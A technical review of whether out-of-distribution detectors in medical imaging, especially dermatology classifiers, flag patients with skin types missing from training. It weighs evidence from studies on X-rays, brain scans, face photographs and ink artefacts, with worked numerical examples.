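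Unlike Kim and colleagues, Roy and colleagues compared unseen diseases with familiar ones, all on dark skin. This matched comparison is a fairer test of disease detection, but it can't show whether the detector responds to dark skin. If dark skin raised all these patients' OOD scores by the same amount, the AUROC would still be 94.3%, but a threshold set for the whole clinic might flag most dark-skinned patients for referral.

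The training data also included types V and VI. They made up 3% of the test cases with a known skin type, and the researchers kept the mix similar across the splits, so the training set probably had about 300 such cases among 10,000. The researchers also trained the networks with colour jitter, which may have made them less responsive to skin colour.

The same data could have shown roughly whether dark skin alone makes an image score as anomalous, by comparing the scores of the 28 familiar-disease cases on types V–VI with those of the 209 on types I–II. The standard error would be about 6 points, small enough to detect a large effect.

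### Is there a direct test?

A search of preprints and the open web in December 2026 found no study that removes a skin type from training and then measures how well OOD scores flag it. The search didn't cover medical databases such as PubMed, so such a study may exist. Some researchers instead train a classifier to recognize skin type.

The closest experiment is in *CAMEO*, where dark skin was scarce in training but not deliberately withheld. Its detector takes the features of 1,500 training images and finds the 64 directions in which they vary most. For a new image, it measures how far the features are from the training average, then computes

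R² = 1 − (distance outside those directions)² / (total distance)²

An R² near 1 means the image differs from the average only in familiar ways. The method flags images below 0.9426, a threshold that flags 5% of a set of familiar images. The average R² was 0.965 on a separate familiar test set and 0.929 on the 100 dark-skin images. The method flagged 37% of the dark-skin images, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 46%. By the rough conversion, that share corresponds to an AUROC of about 80%.

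Half the images in each set were melanomas, so a different share of melanoma can't explain the gap. Differences in clinic and disease stage could still explain it, as discussed in the previous section. *CAMEO* also doesn't report how anyone judged the skin tone of the 100 images.

The R² score can rise as an image moves further from the average. Suppose an image is 4 units from the average along the familiar directions and 1 unit outside them. Its R² is 1 − 1/17, or 0.941, and the detector flags it. If the distance along the familiar directions doubles to 8 units, R² rises to 0.985 and the detector accepts the image. If one of the 64 familiar directions represents brightness, making the skin darker could therefore make an image look less anomalous.

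*Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* trained classifiers on skin types I–II alone and measured their accuracy on darker skin. For neutrophilic dermatoses, a group of inflammatory diseases, accuracy was 31.1% on types III–IV and 24.3% on types V–VI. For psoriasis, accuracy was higher on types V–VI (75.3%) than on types III–IV (49.5%). Adding OOD scores to this design would take little extra work. The psoriasis result suggests that errors don't always increase with distance from the training skin types, although a detector would need them to.

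A set of 165 magnified images from Bogotá includes both lighter and darker skin, so it could supply the light-skin comparison that *CAMEO* lacks. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) used it to test models trained on HAM10000. For one network, precision, the share of lesions called malignant that were malignant, was 89.7% on lighter skin and 48.4% on darker skin. Sensitivity was only slightly lower on darker skin for most models. The precision gap doesn't by itself show that the models perform worse on darker skin, because precision also depends on how common cancer is in each group. For example, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a precision of 80% when half the lesions are malignant but 50% when a fifth are.

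A direct test would also have to account for how the classifier was trained. In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, Tran (2026) studied networks that learned diagnoses from ISIC images while a second training goal discouraged features that could distinguish those images from the Brazilian photographs in PAD-UFES-20. The average AUROC for detecting the Brazilian photographs was about 40% with the Mahalanobis distance and 41–42% with nearest-neighbour distances, so they looked more familiar than new ISIC images did. A simple classifier trained on the same features to tell the two collections apart reached 72–81%, which shows that the features still contained information that the distance scores did not capture.

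Tran didn't split the results by skin type, and the networks' training included unlabelled PAD-UFES-20 images. But some fairness methods, including one that *CAMEO* tested as a baseline, use the same technique to make a classifier ignore skin tone. If such a method works as intended, a distance-based detector that uses the classifier's features may no longer flag an unseen skin type, even if the classifier still makes more mistakes on it.

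## How well are other unseen populations detected?

There is no direct test on an unseen skin type, so the closest evidence comes from experiments that withheld other groups, such as women or children, from training. Those results apply only partly, because these groups often differ from the training patients in body shape or disease, whereas a new skin type differs mainly in colour.

### Women, when the classifier trained only on men

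Anthony and Kamnitsas trained networks on men's chest X-rays to recognize pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They then measured how well different scores separated women's X-rays from new X-rays of men. All the images came from the CheXpert collection and showed no pacemakers, catheters or other support devices. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage for two standard convolutional networks.

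| Score | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 58.3 | 57.7 |
| ODIN, tuned on OOD images | 60.4 | 64.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last hidden layer | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance, sum over layers | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| Same sum without the last hidden layer | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance, best layer | 72.2 | 76.3 |

By the rough conversion used earlier, a threshold that flags 5% of men would flag about 7% of women at ResNet18's last hidden layer and 21% at its best layer. But the researchers identified the best layer from the results on women's X-rays, which a developer with no images of the unseen group couldn't do.

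The network's features may still contain information about sex despite the weak result at the last hidden layer. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) examined a model trained to recognize diseases in CheXpert images and found that its features could predict a patient's sex with an AUROC of 93%, age with 82% and race with 77%. That model was trained on both sexes, so the comparison is loose, but the result is consistent with Tran's finding that distance scores can miss information the features contain.

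This test is in some ways cleaner than most of those on darker skin, because both groups came from the same collection and the classifier's task stayed the same. But sex changes the shapes in an X-ray, and leaving one sex out of training may reduce accuracy less than leaving out darker skin. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) found that some chest X-ray models did worse on women even when trained only on women, and that the gaps between the sexes varied between datasets.

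### Why does the best layer vary?

Anthony and Kamnitsas computed the distance after every operation in ResNet18. Women's X-rays were easiest to detect after operation 44, and X-rays with pacemakers after operation 51. Grey squares pasted onto the images were easier to detect in earlier layers, and white rings were easiest to detect at a different depth from the squares.

The experiments don't establish the cause, but a likely one is the structure of a convolutional network. A unit in an early layer depends on a small patch of the image, so it can respond to brightness, colour or an edge. Deeper units combine many patches and can respond to larger structures, such as the outline of a chest. The last hidden layer may keep little information beyond what is needed for the diagnosis. A shift should therefore be easiest to detect after the network has combined enough of the image to represent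 the shift, but before later layers discard that information.

Adding up the distances from all layers avoids having to choose one, but it can make a new population harder to detect. If the population raises the distance in one layer by one standard deviation, that layer alone gives an AUROC of 76%. When we add nine independent layers whose distances don't change, the shift is still 1 but the standard deviation of the sum is √10, or about 3.2, so the AUROC drops to 59%. Giving the useful layer more weight would help, but Anthony and Kamnitsas found that the best weights for detecting squares made rings harder to detect.

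Their alternative, multi-branch Mahalanobis, uses several detectors. It divides the network into four branches at the points where the feature maps shrink. Within each branch b, it standardizes the distance d_ℓ from each layer and adds up the results:

S_b(x) = Σ (d_ℓ(x) − m_ℓ) / s_ℓ

Here m_ℓ and s_ℓ are the mean and standard deviation of that layer's distance across the training images, so no layer dominates just because its distances are large. The system flags an image if any branch exceeds its own threshold.

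When only ReLU outputs were used, the best branch had an AUROC of 71.8% for women on ResNet18 and 76.4% on VGG16, about the same as the best single layers. The researchers also chose four thresholds that worked for both women and pacemakers. These gave a balanced accuracy of 67.3% for women, compared with 64.9% for an optimized weighted sum and 50% for guessing. They present this as an upper bound because they tuned the thresholds on the same two shifts.

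Using several detectors also produces more false alarms. If four independent branches each flag 5% of familiar images, together they flag 18.5%. To keep the total at 5%, each branch could flag only about 1.3%. If just one branch responded to the new population, with an AUROC of 72%, the system would flag about 12% of that population, instead of the 21% that branch would flag if used alone at a 5% false-alarm rate. The loss would be smaller in practice, because the branches' scores are probably correlated and more than one may respond.

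For skin tone, the best layer could be earlier than for sex, because colour is visible in a small patch. That would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that scans including early layers did better on dark skin. But no layer is a safe default. The last hidden layer did badly on women's X-rays, yet *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a comparison of detectors on medical images, ranked the Mahalanobis distance at that layer fourth overall.

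### Children and African patients in brain scans

Lotfi and colleagues also tested their normalizing flow on MRI scans of gliomas, a type of brain tumour. The classifier had learned from adults' scans to distinguish glioblastoma, the most aggressive form, from lower-grade tumours. The OOD scans came from 99 children and from 60 adults in sub-Saharan Africa. For comparison, the researchers corrupted familiar scans in ten ways, such as adding noise or cropping out half of the image.

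| OOD scans | AUROC | Familiar scans flagged in order to catch 95% of OOD scans |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted scans, average of ten kinds | 91.0% | 24% |
| Children | 80.5% | 72% |
| Sub-Saharan African adults | 60.1% | 85% |

The African result is barely distinguishable from chance, with a 95% interval of about 51% to 69% by the Hanley–McNeil formula. But the same detector did better across all the shifts in the benchmark, where its AUROC was 84.6%, compared with 80.9% for the Mahalanobis distance and 46.6% for maximum probability.

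*From Adults to Children* (2026) notes that children's chest X-rays differ from adults' in anatomy, in how common each disease is and in how some findings look. The last two differences also apply to skin type, but the difference in anatomy has no close equivalent. The study tests how accurate adult-trained models are on children, not whether a detector would flag them.

The African cohort is a poorer analogue, because skin colour doesn't appear in a brain scan. The scans differ mainly in how clinics made them and how advanced the disease was. Adewole, Rudie and colleagues (2023), in *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge 2023*, report that scans from the region have poor contrast and resolution, and that patients often arrive late in the disease. Kaşkaya and Şen (2026), in *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit*, compared 95 glioma patients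 from the African collection with 24 from the collection that Lotfi and colleagues used for training. The median tumour volume was 163 cm³ in the African group and 100 cm³ in the other. The African scans came from 1.5-tesla machines, while the training collection also included scans from stronger 3-tesla machines.

Differences between scanners should make the African scans easier to detect, so the AUROC for a change of patients alone could be lower than 60.1%. However, the detector may be insensitive to low resolution, the most obvious difference. When Lotfi and colleagues lowered the resolution of familiar scans, the AUROC was only 61.6%, almost the same as for the African cohort. Preprocessing may also hide some scanner differences, because it aligns every scan to one template and resamples it to the same grid.

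The choice of familiar scans could also have lowered the result. The ID test set combined 75 scans from the training collection with 80 from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland, that supplied no training data. The AUROC against the full set is the weighted average of the AUROCs against these two groups. If the Bern scans looked just as unusual as the African ones, the AUROC would be 50% against the Bern scans and about 71% against those from the training collection.

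Earlier evidence makes this explanation less likely. In *Multi-layer Aggregation as a key to feature-based OOD detection*, Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2023) tested nine scores on scans from the same Bern collection, using a network that outlines tumours. Eight of the scores had an AUROC between 36% and 56%, so they mostly failed to detect the change of hospital. The ninth reached 84%, which shows that detection depends on the score used. None of the nine was a normalizing flow.

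A detector can also respond to age and sex even when both were well represented in training. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained six methods to flag unusual points within a scan, using scans of healthy brains from both sexes and from people aged 6 to 89. All six falsely flagged more healthy tissue in older people than in younger ones, and more in men than in women. False alarms were most common on a set of 1.5-tesla scans, which the researchers attribute to lower image quality and the small number of such scans in training. The false flags described earlier would be the equivalent for skin type.

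### Racial groups in face photographs

Photographs of faces are closer to dermatology images, because they show skin colour. In *Face4FairShifts*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used FairFace, a set of 108,501 photographs labelled with seven racial groups. They left out each group in turn, trained a network to classify age on the other six, and tested whether OOD scores could detect the missing group. The average AUROC was 52.4% for DDU, a feature-based score, and between 51% and 52% for maximum probability.

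These results are close to chance, but one group could be easier to detect than the average suggests. The seven groups include White, Middle Eastern and Latino people, whose skin tones overlap considerably, so leaving out one of these three may hardly change the range of colours in training. Leaving out Black people would be a better test of unseen dark skin. If the AUROC were 50% for each of the other six groups, an average of 52.4% would put the AUROC for Black people at about 67%.

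The scores also did poorly on much larger changes, with an AUROC of only 64–66% when Lin and colleagues withheld one of four image styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches). The FairFace result therefore partly reflects poor detectors, but it still suggests that a visible difference between populations isn't always enough to produce a usable warning.

### Gradual changes in age and brightness

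Skin tone varies continuously, so it matters how quickly detection improves as images differ more from the training data. Park, Hong and colleagues measured this in three experiments in *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021). They trained one network to recognize sex from the faces of 26-year-olds and tested it on younger faces. They trained another to recognize sex from X-rays of children's hands and tested it on darkened or brightened X-rays. A third classified book reviews from 2005 as positive or negative, and they tested it on later reviews.

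The table gives AUROCs as percentages. The Mahalanobis distances come from the last hidden layer, and the final column shows the effect of a changed training loss, explained below.

| Test data | Maximum probability | Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis distance, changed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces aged 21 | 53.8 | 49.5 | 55.3 |
| Faces aged 15–16 | 69.4 | 59.9 | 70.7 |
| Faces aged 1 | 80.7 | 51.2 | 90.3 |
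| Hand X-rays, brightness 0.6 | 52.3 | 64.5 | 74.6 |
| Hand X-rays, brightness 0.4 | 55.7 | 79.5 | 89.8 |
| Hand X-rays, brightness 0.2 | 71.7 | 93.7 | 98.0 |
| Reviews from 2014 | 38.9 | 76.8 | 76.7 |

Small shifts were almost undetectable, and larger ones weren't always easier to detect. For example, the Mahalanobis distance detected teenagers better than one-year-olds. Park and colleagues explain that as faces get younger, their features move away from one sex's cluster but towards the other's, so they never get far from the training data.

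Of these shifts, the change in brightness is the most like a change in skin tone. For a neutral grey, reducing lightness from 70 to 35 roughly halves the pixel values, which would fall between the X-rays with brightness factors of 0.6 and 0.4. At those two levels, maximum probability barely beat chance and the Mahalanobis distance reached 65–80%. The comparison is rough because the researchers darkened the whole X-ray, whereas darker skin changes the contrast between a lesion and its surroundings.

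### Three cases, and what they would mean for skin tone

Park and colleagues explain the differences between scores by where the new images' features lie.

| Decision boundary | Training data | Confidence-based scores | Distance-based scores | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Near | Work | Fail | Younger faces |
| Far | Far | Fail | Work | Later reviews |
| Near | Far | Work | Work | Very dark or bright X-rays |

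A hypothetical skin classifier has two features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a diagnosis. Malignant images centre on (2, 0) and benign ones on (−2, 0), so the decision boundary is where the first feature is 0. As in the earlier two-feature example, the detector flags images whose squared distance is above about 6.

An image at (0, 0) is on the boundary, so confidence is 50%, but its squared distance to either centre is only 4, so only the confidence score flags it. The classifier very confidently diagnoses an image at (6, 0) as malignant, but its squared distance is 16, so only the distance score flags it. At (0, 4), confidence is 50% and the squared distance is 20, so both scores flag the image.

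Nobody has shown which case applies to an unseen skin type. Lower contrast on darker skin could place a melanoma between the benign and malignant clusters, where only confidence scores would flag it as out-of-distribution. If the classifier has learned to associate dark pigment with malignancy, the melanoma could instead fall beyond the malignant cluster, where only distance scores would flag it. Both scores would work if contrast fell and the new skin colour also changed a feature that rarely varied in training.

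Detection could also vary by lesion type within one skin tone. Suppose the skin tone adds 4 to the first feature. Melanomas move from (2, 0) to (6, 0), so the distance score flags them. Benign moles move from (−2, 0) to (2, 0), the middle of the malignant cluster, so the classifier classifies them as malignant and neither score flags them.

Park and colleagues leave out this fourth position, far from the boundary but close to the training data, because they don't count such data as shifted. That makes sense if "shifted" refers to the network's features. But a patient's skin type can be new even when the image's features are close to those of the training data, so for dermatology the fourth position can't be ruled out by definition.

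Their changed training loss is meant to help distance scores when new images fall between the clusters:

L = L_CE + L_dist + L_entropy

L_CE is the usual classification loss. The other two terms are

L_dist = λ₁ × (average distance between class centres) / √D

L_entropy = λ₂ × D / Σ Var(zᵢ) + λ₃ × (average squared correlation between features)

where D is the number of features and Var(zᵢ) is the variance of feature i. Because λ₁ is negative, training pushes the class centres apart. In the example above, moving them to (5, 0) and (−5, 0) would raise the squared distance of an image at (0, 0) from 4 to 25, provided the clusters stayed equally narrow.

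On its own, L_dist often made the network separate the classes using very few features, so shifted images stayed close to the training data. L_entropy counters this by rewarding features that vary and are uncorrelated. With both terms, the AUROC for detecting one-year-olds' faces rose from 51.2% to 90.3%, while accuracy on familiar faces fell only from 94.6% to 94.1%.

The same change might help with dark-skin images that fall between the malignant and benign clusters, although the developer would have to retrain the classifier. It wouldn't help with moles that fall inside the malignant cluster, and the loss doesn't specifically require the network to keep information about skin colour.

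## Why can a colour change escape detection when a change in the lesion does not?

A photograph of skin can differ from a classifier's training images by showing a new disease, an object such as a pen mark, or a new skin colour around the lesion. A detector may catch one of these changes and miss another. Most of the evidence on colour comes from pen marks and colour charts, and only part of it applies to skin tone.

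### New diseases are hard to detect too

Detectors often miss changes in the lesion as well. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained networks to distinguish melanomas from moles, then tested them on actinic keratoses (rough patches from sun damage) and seborrheic keratoses (harmless waxy growths). Their main network was less confident on both than on moles, but about as confident as on melanomas. The differences from melanoma could easily be chance (P = 0.754 and 0.480). A confidence threshold that referred most of the keratoses would probably refer most of the melanomas too, so the network would be of little use for detecting melanoma.

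Young and colleagues also tried the gambler's loss, a training method that lets a network abstain from making a prediction. The resulting networks abstained no more often on keratoses than on melanomas.

Training does little to make a classifier learn features that distinguish a new class from the classes it was trained on. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

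General-purpose features did little better on skin lesions. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) treated moles and melanomas as OOD and other skin lesions as familiar. The AUROC was 49.0% for maximum probability and 57.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. Their own score reached 59.2% by compressing and rebuilding the features, then applying the Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction errors. They trained on only 1,535 familiar images, which may have lowered the results.

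### Ink and colour charts

An artefact may be easier to detect if it is the same colour as a lesion. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) named this effect after a psychology experiment. People counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit. Later experiments found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching.

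The researchers trained classifiers to label skin lesions as malignant or benign, using ISIC images without ink, rulers or colour charts. The out-of-distribution images contained ink or a colour chart. The researchers labelled the artefacts by colour in 11,355 images, including a few photographs of pills and metal nuts. They tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks, with 3,795 combinations of settings, and trained each classifier 25 times.

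They measured similarity by the distance between average colours:

distance = √[(R₁ − R₂)² + (G₁ − G₂)² + (B₁ − B₂)²]

The lesions had an average red, green and blue value of (176, 116, 77), a medium brown. Black charts averaged (66, 61, 60), 124 units from the lesion average. Yellow charts were 86 units away and counted as similar to the lesions, while white charts were 100 units away and counted as dissimilar.

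With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Across the ISIC ink and chart tests, feature-based methods scored an average of 7.1 points lower on dissimilar colours than on similar ones. For confidence-based methods the drop was 1.5 points.

The table gives AUROCs as percentages for two scores on three networks. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches.

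| Network and score | Ink, similar | Ink, dissimilar | Charts, similar | Charts, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Mahalanobis distance | 77.0 | 63.6 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| ResNet18, maximum probability | 69.8 | 68.7 | 57.5 | 55.4 |
| VGG16, Mahalanobis distance | 80.0 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 74.1 |
| VGG16, maximum probability | 60.1 | 59.8 | 45.5 | 45.0 |
| ViT-B/32, Mahalanobis distance | 79.5 | 69.4 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
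| ViT-B/32, maximum probability | 69.2 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 58.6 |

The Mahalanobis distance depended heavily on colour when detecting ink, but hardly at all when detecting charts. By the rough conversion used earlier, a ResNet18 detector that flags 5% of familiar images would flag about 27% of images with red ink and 12% of those with ink of other colours. Maximum probability depended much less on colour, but it was poor at detecting charts of any colour.

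The dissimilar inks also made the classifier's diagnoses less accurate than on familiar images, by about 20 points for images with purple ink and about 9 points for those with black ink.

### How strong is the evidence that colour is the cause?

The result for red ink comes from only 22 images. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, an AUROC of 77.0% on so few images has a 95% interval of about ±12 points. Averaging over 25 training runs reduces the variation due to training but not the uncertainty due to the small sample, because every run used the same 22 images. The gap between 77.0% and 63.6% is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

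The choice of settings may also have widened the gap. Anthony and colleagues reported results for each type of artefact at the setting that worked best for it. For the Mahalanobis distance, that meant choosing among 66 points in ResNet18. The best of many results is more likely to be high by chance when the sample is small, and there were 22 images with red ink against 2,342 with the other colours. Red ink was easier to detect than purple or black at most layers, but not at all of them.

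Recolouring the charts gave a better-controlled comparison because it left their shape and the rest of the image unchanged. When the researchers turned the red, orange and yellow charts black, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on ResNet18 fell from 96.7% to 93.8%. When they gave the other charts the average colour of a lesion, the AUROC rose from 95.4% to 96.1%. Both changes are in the expected direction but much smaller than the gap for ink, which the researchers did not recolour.

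The X-ray experiment tested whether the effect depends on which features the classifier uses. The researchers trained networks to recognize an enlarged heart, which looks bright on an X-ray, and pasted small squares covering 1% of the image onto new X-rays. The AUROC for detecting the squares was on average 6.31% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. They then darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the networks. After that, the AUROC was lower for the brightest squares instead, by an average of 4.28%.

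This reversal is the best evidence for the effect, but darkening the hearts also changed the images that the detector compares new ones with. Darkening a body part irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as a shoulder, would have helped separate the two explanations. If that had also reversed the trend, the classifier's focus on the heart could not be the reason.

Some detectors showed similar drops without using the classifier. One was Deep SVDD, which trains its own network to place familiar images close together. Another learns to spot patches pasted in from other images. These detectors weren't trained to diagnose lesions, so that training can't explain their drops, although the lesions in their training images may still have influenced what they learned.

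The tests on industrial photographs add little evidence. They included only 16 images of metal nuts with ink, and the paper is inconsistent about whether blue or black ink counts as similar to the nut. By its measurements, the two inks are almost equally close to the nut, at 41 and 45 units.

### Does high variance explain the effect?

Anthony and colleagues suggest that feature-based scores miss dissimilar colours because colour lies along directions in which the features already vary widely. The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to such directions, as in the earlier two-feature example.

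To test this, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation across the training images. For each direction k, they measured how well an image's position along it separated artefacts of similar and dissimilar colours:

I_k = max(AUROC_k, 1 − AUROC_k)

A value of 50% means the direction carries no information about the artefact's colour, and 100% means it separates the two groups perfectly. At an early layer of ResNet18, the rank correlation between I_k and the variance was 0.47, so high-variance directions tended to be more sensitive to colour, but with many exceptions.

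Di Salvo and colleagues found a related pattern in microscope images of cells. The ratio of OOD to familiar deviation was 1.64 times as large in directions where familiar images varied little as in directions where they varied a lot. Giving more weight to low-variance directions therefore improves detection on average, but makes any change that lies mainly in high-variance directions harder to detect.

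However, high variance alone can't explain why black ink would be harder to detect than red. Suppose both inks shift a shape feature by 2 standard deviations, and black ink also shifts an independent colour feature by 1.5. The squared distance is 4 for red ink and 4 + 2.25 = 6.25 for black. Higher variance makes the colour term smaller but never negative, so black ink should be at least as easy to detect as red.

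Something else must lower the score for black ink. A network trained on reddish-brown lesions may respond less to the shape of a black stroke. If the shape shift were only 1, the squared distance for black ink would be 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, which is below the 4 for red. Black ink could also move some features towards the training average, which would reduce the distance. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, because it compares the two groups of artefacts with each other, not with clean images.

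### Colour jitter and projection

Anthony and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by jittering the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. They also tried removing the colour-sensitive directions from the features before computing the score:

F⊥ = (I − UUᵀ)F

Here F is an image's feature list, I is the identity matrix, and the columns of U are the directions to remove. The researchers found those directions using images with charts, then tested the result on images with ink. The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on ResNet18 as a percentage.

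| Change to the method | Ink, similar | Ink, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 63.6 |
| Light colour jitter | 85.6 | 70.9 |
| Heavy colour jitter | 87.3 | 75.2 |
| Two directions removed | 77.2 | 67.0 |
| Five directions removed | 77.5 | 75.8 |
| Ten directions removed | 53.7 | 59.4 |

Jitter made both groups of ink easier to detect but left most of the gap between them. Heavy jitter also reduced the classifier's accuracy on familiar images by 5.5 points. For maximum probability, however, heavy jitter lowered the AUROC for red ink from 69.8% to 58.4% and raised it for the other colours from 68.7% to 71.7%, so red ink became the harder group to detect.

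Removing five directions nearly closed the gap, but removing ten made detection worse than removing none. The benefit also depends on the score. For two scores based on the overall size of the features, removing five directions raised the AUROC for dissimilar ink from 52.9% to 74.5% and from 48.5% to 76.8%. For XOOD-M, which uses extreme activations, the AUROC fell from 63.9% to 61.0% for dissimilar ink and from 80.8% to 68.5% for red ink.

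Removing information can improve detection because it also removes irrelevant variation. Suppose a detector uses six independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an ink mark shifts one of them by 2. With a threshold of 12.6 on the squared distance from the mean, the detector flags 5% of familiar images and 27% of images with ink. If we remove the five features that the ink doesn't affect, a threshold of 3.8 keeps the rate for familiar images at 5%, and the detector flags 52% of images with ink.

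If a change affects only the features we remove, the detector flags just 5% of the changed images, the same as for familiar ones. Ink still has an unusual shape after we remove the colour-sensitive directions, but a new skin tone may differ from familiar ones in little besides colour. Although removing these directions worked for ink, it could therefore make an unseen skin type harder to detect.

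Feature directions chosen using one kind of OOD image may also work poorly for another. Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best revealed one set of OOD images, which improved detection of that set but worsened it for two others. Anthony and colleagues found that directions chosen using charts also worked for ink, but both are coloured objects placed on or beside the skin.

Only one of the 40 methods showed no drop on any of the three ISIC benchmarks, and it used neither remedy. It rebuilds each image with a diffusion model and measures the error pixel by pixel. However, it takes 4.8 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for the Mahalanobis distance. Like the autoencoders described earlier, it could also miss a new skin tone.

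### Can a classifier ignore colour without blinding its detector?

Developers often want a classifier to ignore skin colour, so that it gives the same diagnosis for the same disease on any skin. This conflicts with using the classifier's features to detect unseen skin types, which requires those features to change with skin colour.

*CIRCLe* shows the conflict in its training loss. It uses an image generator to make a copy of each training photograph in another skin type, then adds a penalty for any difference between the features r of the original and r′ of the copy:

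L = L_cls + λ‖r − r′‖²

L_cls is the usual classification loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty reached zero, r and r′ would be identical, so every confidence-based score and every feature-based score computed from r would be the same for both images. Only the pixels or earlier layers could still reveal the change.

Real training doesn't reach that point, and *CIRCLe* didn't test OOD detection. Accuracy rose only from 47.1% to 48.8% over all skin types and from 50.7% to 51.2% on type VI, where the difference was well within the variation between runs. A developer could therefore lose much of the detector's sensitivity to skin colour for little improvement on the darkest skin.

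Making a network less sensitive to colour can be worthwhile if it improves accuracy on images from new sources. Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology*, trained two networks to find tumours in stained tissue slides from one scanner and tested them on slides from two others. Accuracy fell by an average of 21.7 points on the new scanners. When the researchers randomly changed the colours of the training images, strongly enough to make them look unnatural, the drop was only 4.75 points. After this training, one of the networks appeared to ignore colour completely.

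They also measured how much the features shifted between scanners:

R = (1/L) Σ W(pᵢ, qᵢ)

For each filter i of the L filters in the last convolutional layer, pᵢ is the distribution of its average activation on the training images, and qᵢ is the distribution on the new images. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the values must move to turn one distribution into the other. Changing the colours of the training images greatly reduced the shift R. A detector that relied on R would have raised fewer alarms, which was mostly appropriate because the classifier now made fewer mistakes.

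The features can stop showing the colour change while the classifier still makes mistakes. Suppose a developer makes dark-skin copies of training images by darkening every pixel, so that a pink patch of eczema becomes a darker pink. The network learns to ignore skin tone, but it isn't trained on the purple or grey that inflammation can produce on dark skin. It may then misdiagnose a patient with dark skin without giving the detector any sign that the skin is unfamiliar.

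Tran's experiment suggests that switching to another score may not help when networks have learned to hide the difference between two image collections. On those networks, two scores other than the distance scores, energy and a kernel density estimate, had average AUROCs of 44.7% and 41.7%. An ordinary network averaged 82.8% across the distance scores, but it also had 2,048 features instead of 16 and was trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from hiding the difference.

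A developer could try to make the network insensitive to lighting but not to pigment. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) notes that ordinary colour jitter harms performance on tasks in which colour matters, such as recognizing birds or vegetables, and proposes imitating only the colour changes that real light sources produce. In dermatology, this might stop the network from responding to a warmer lamp while preserving its response to darker skin. The separation would be imperfect, because lighting and pigment can change the same pixels in similar ways.

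Whether developers should try to detect unfamiliar images or classify them accurately depends partly on how the change affects the signs needed for a diagnosis. Anthony and colleagues argue that a classifier should not be expected to cope with every covariate shift, because some artefacts hide or distort those signs. Ink drawn over a mole can do this. Darker skin changes how a disease looks, but a dermatologist can still diagnose it, so accurate diagnosis is a reasonable goal for developers who have suitable training images. Until developers have those images, a detector that responds to skin colour remains useful.

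### Does the effect extend to skin tone?

Anthony and colleagues did not test skin tone. Taken literally, the effect would predict different results for different tones. Consider three illustrative skin colours and their distances from the average lesion in the study:

| Skin colour | Red, green, blue | Distance from lesion colour |
|---|---|---|
| Light | (230, 190, 170) | 130 |
| Medium brown | (150, 100, 75) | 31 |
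| Very dark brown | (70, 50, 40) | 130 |

Medium brown skin should be easy to detect as unseen because it is close to the colour of the lesions, while very dark skin should be hard to detect. Light skin is as far from the lesion colour as very dark skin is, but it is common in training, so the detector does not need to flag it. This would be bad for patients, because the detector would miss those whose skin differs most from the training images.

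The prediction may not hold, however, because skin covers most of the image, so a weak local response to skin tone can shift the average more than a strong response to a small object. Suppose a feature map responds 10 units more strongly wherever there is red ink, and the ink covers 2% of the image. The average response over the whole image then rises by 0.2. A new skin tone that raises the response by 1 unit over 90% of the image raises the average by 0.9.

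The chart results support this argument. Anthony and colleagues excluded charts covering more than 10% of the image because detectors found them almost perfectly in every colour. This result doesn't necessarily apply to a new skin tone, even though skin usually covers far more than 10% of the image. A large chart adds straight edges, a printed shape and often a colour that skin never has, while darker skin covers a large area without adding any of these.

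Covering a large area can also make a change harder to detect. A new skin tone affects the whole frame, but so does variation in lighting, which can hide the new tone. The training images contain no ink, so no similar variation hides the shape of an ink mark.

Distance scores did better on tissue slides. When Di Salvo and colleagues tested images from new scanners, which affect the whole picture, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 92.6%, compared with 46.7% for maximum probability. The same distance score reached only 57.2% on unfamiliar skin lesions. But a scanner can change sharpness and noise as well as colour, so these results don't show that the score would detect a change in colour alone.

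There is also some evidence that skin classifiers retain information about skin tone. The model in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* received no skin-type labels, so it must have treated dark skin differently because of something in the images, possibly skin colour. However, that model was trained on a range of skin types, and a network trained only on light skin is less likely to learn such a feature.

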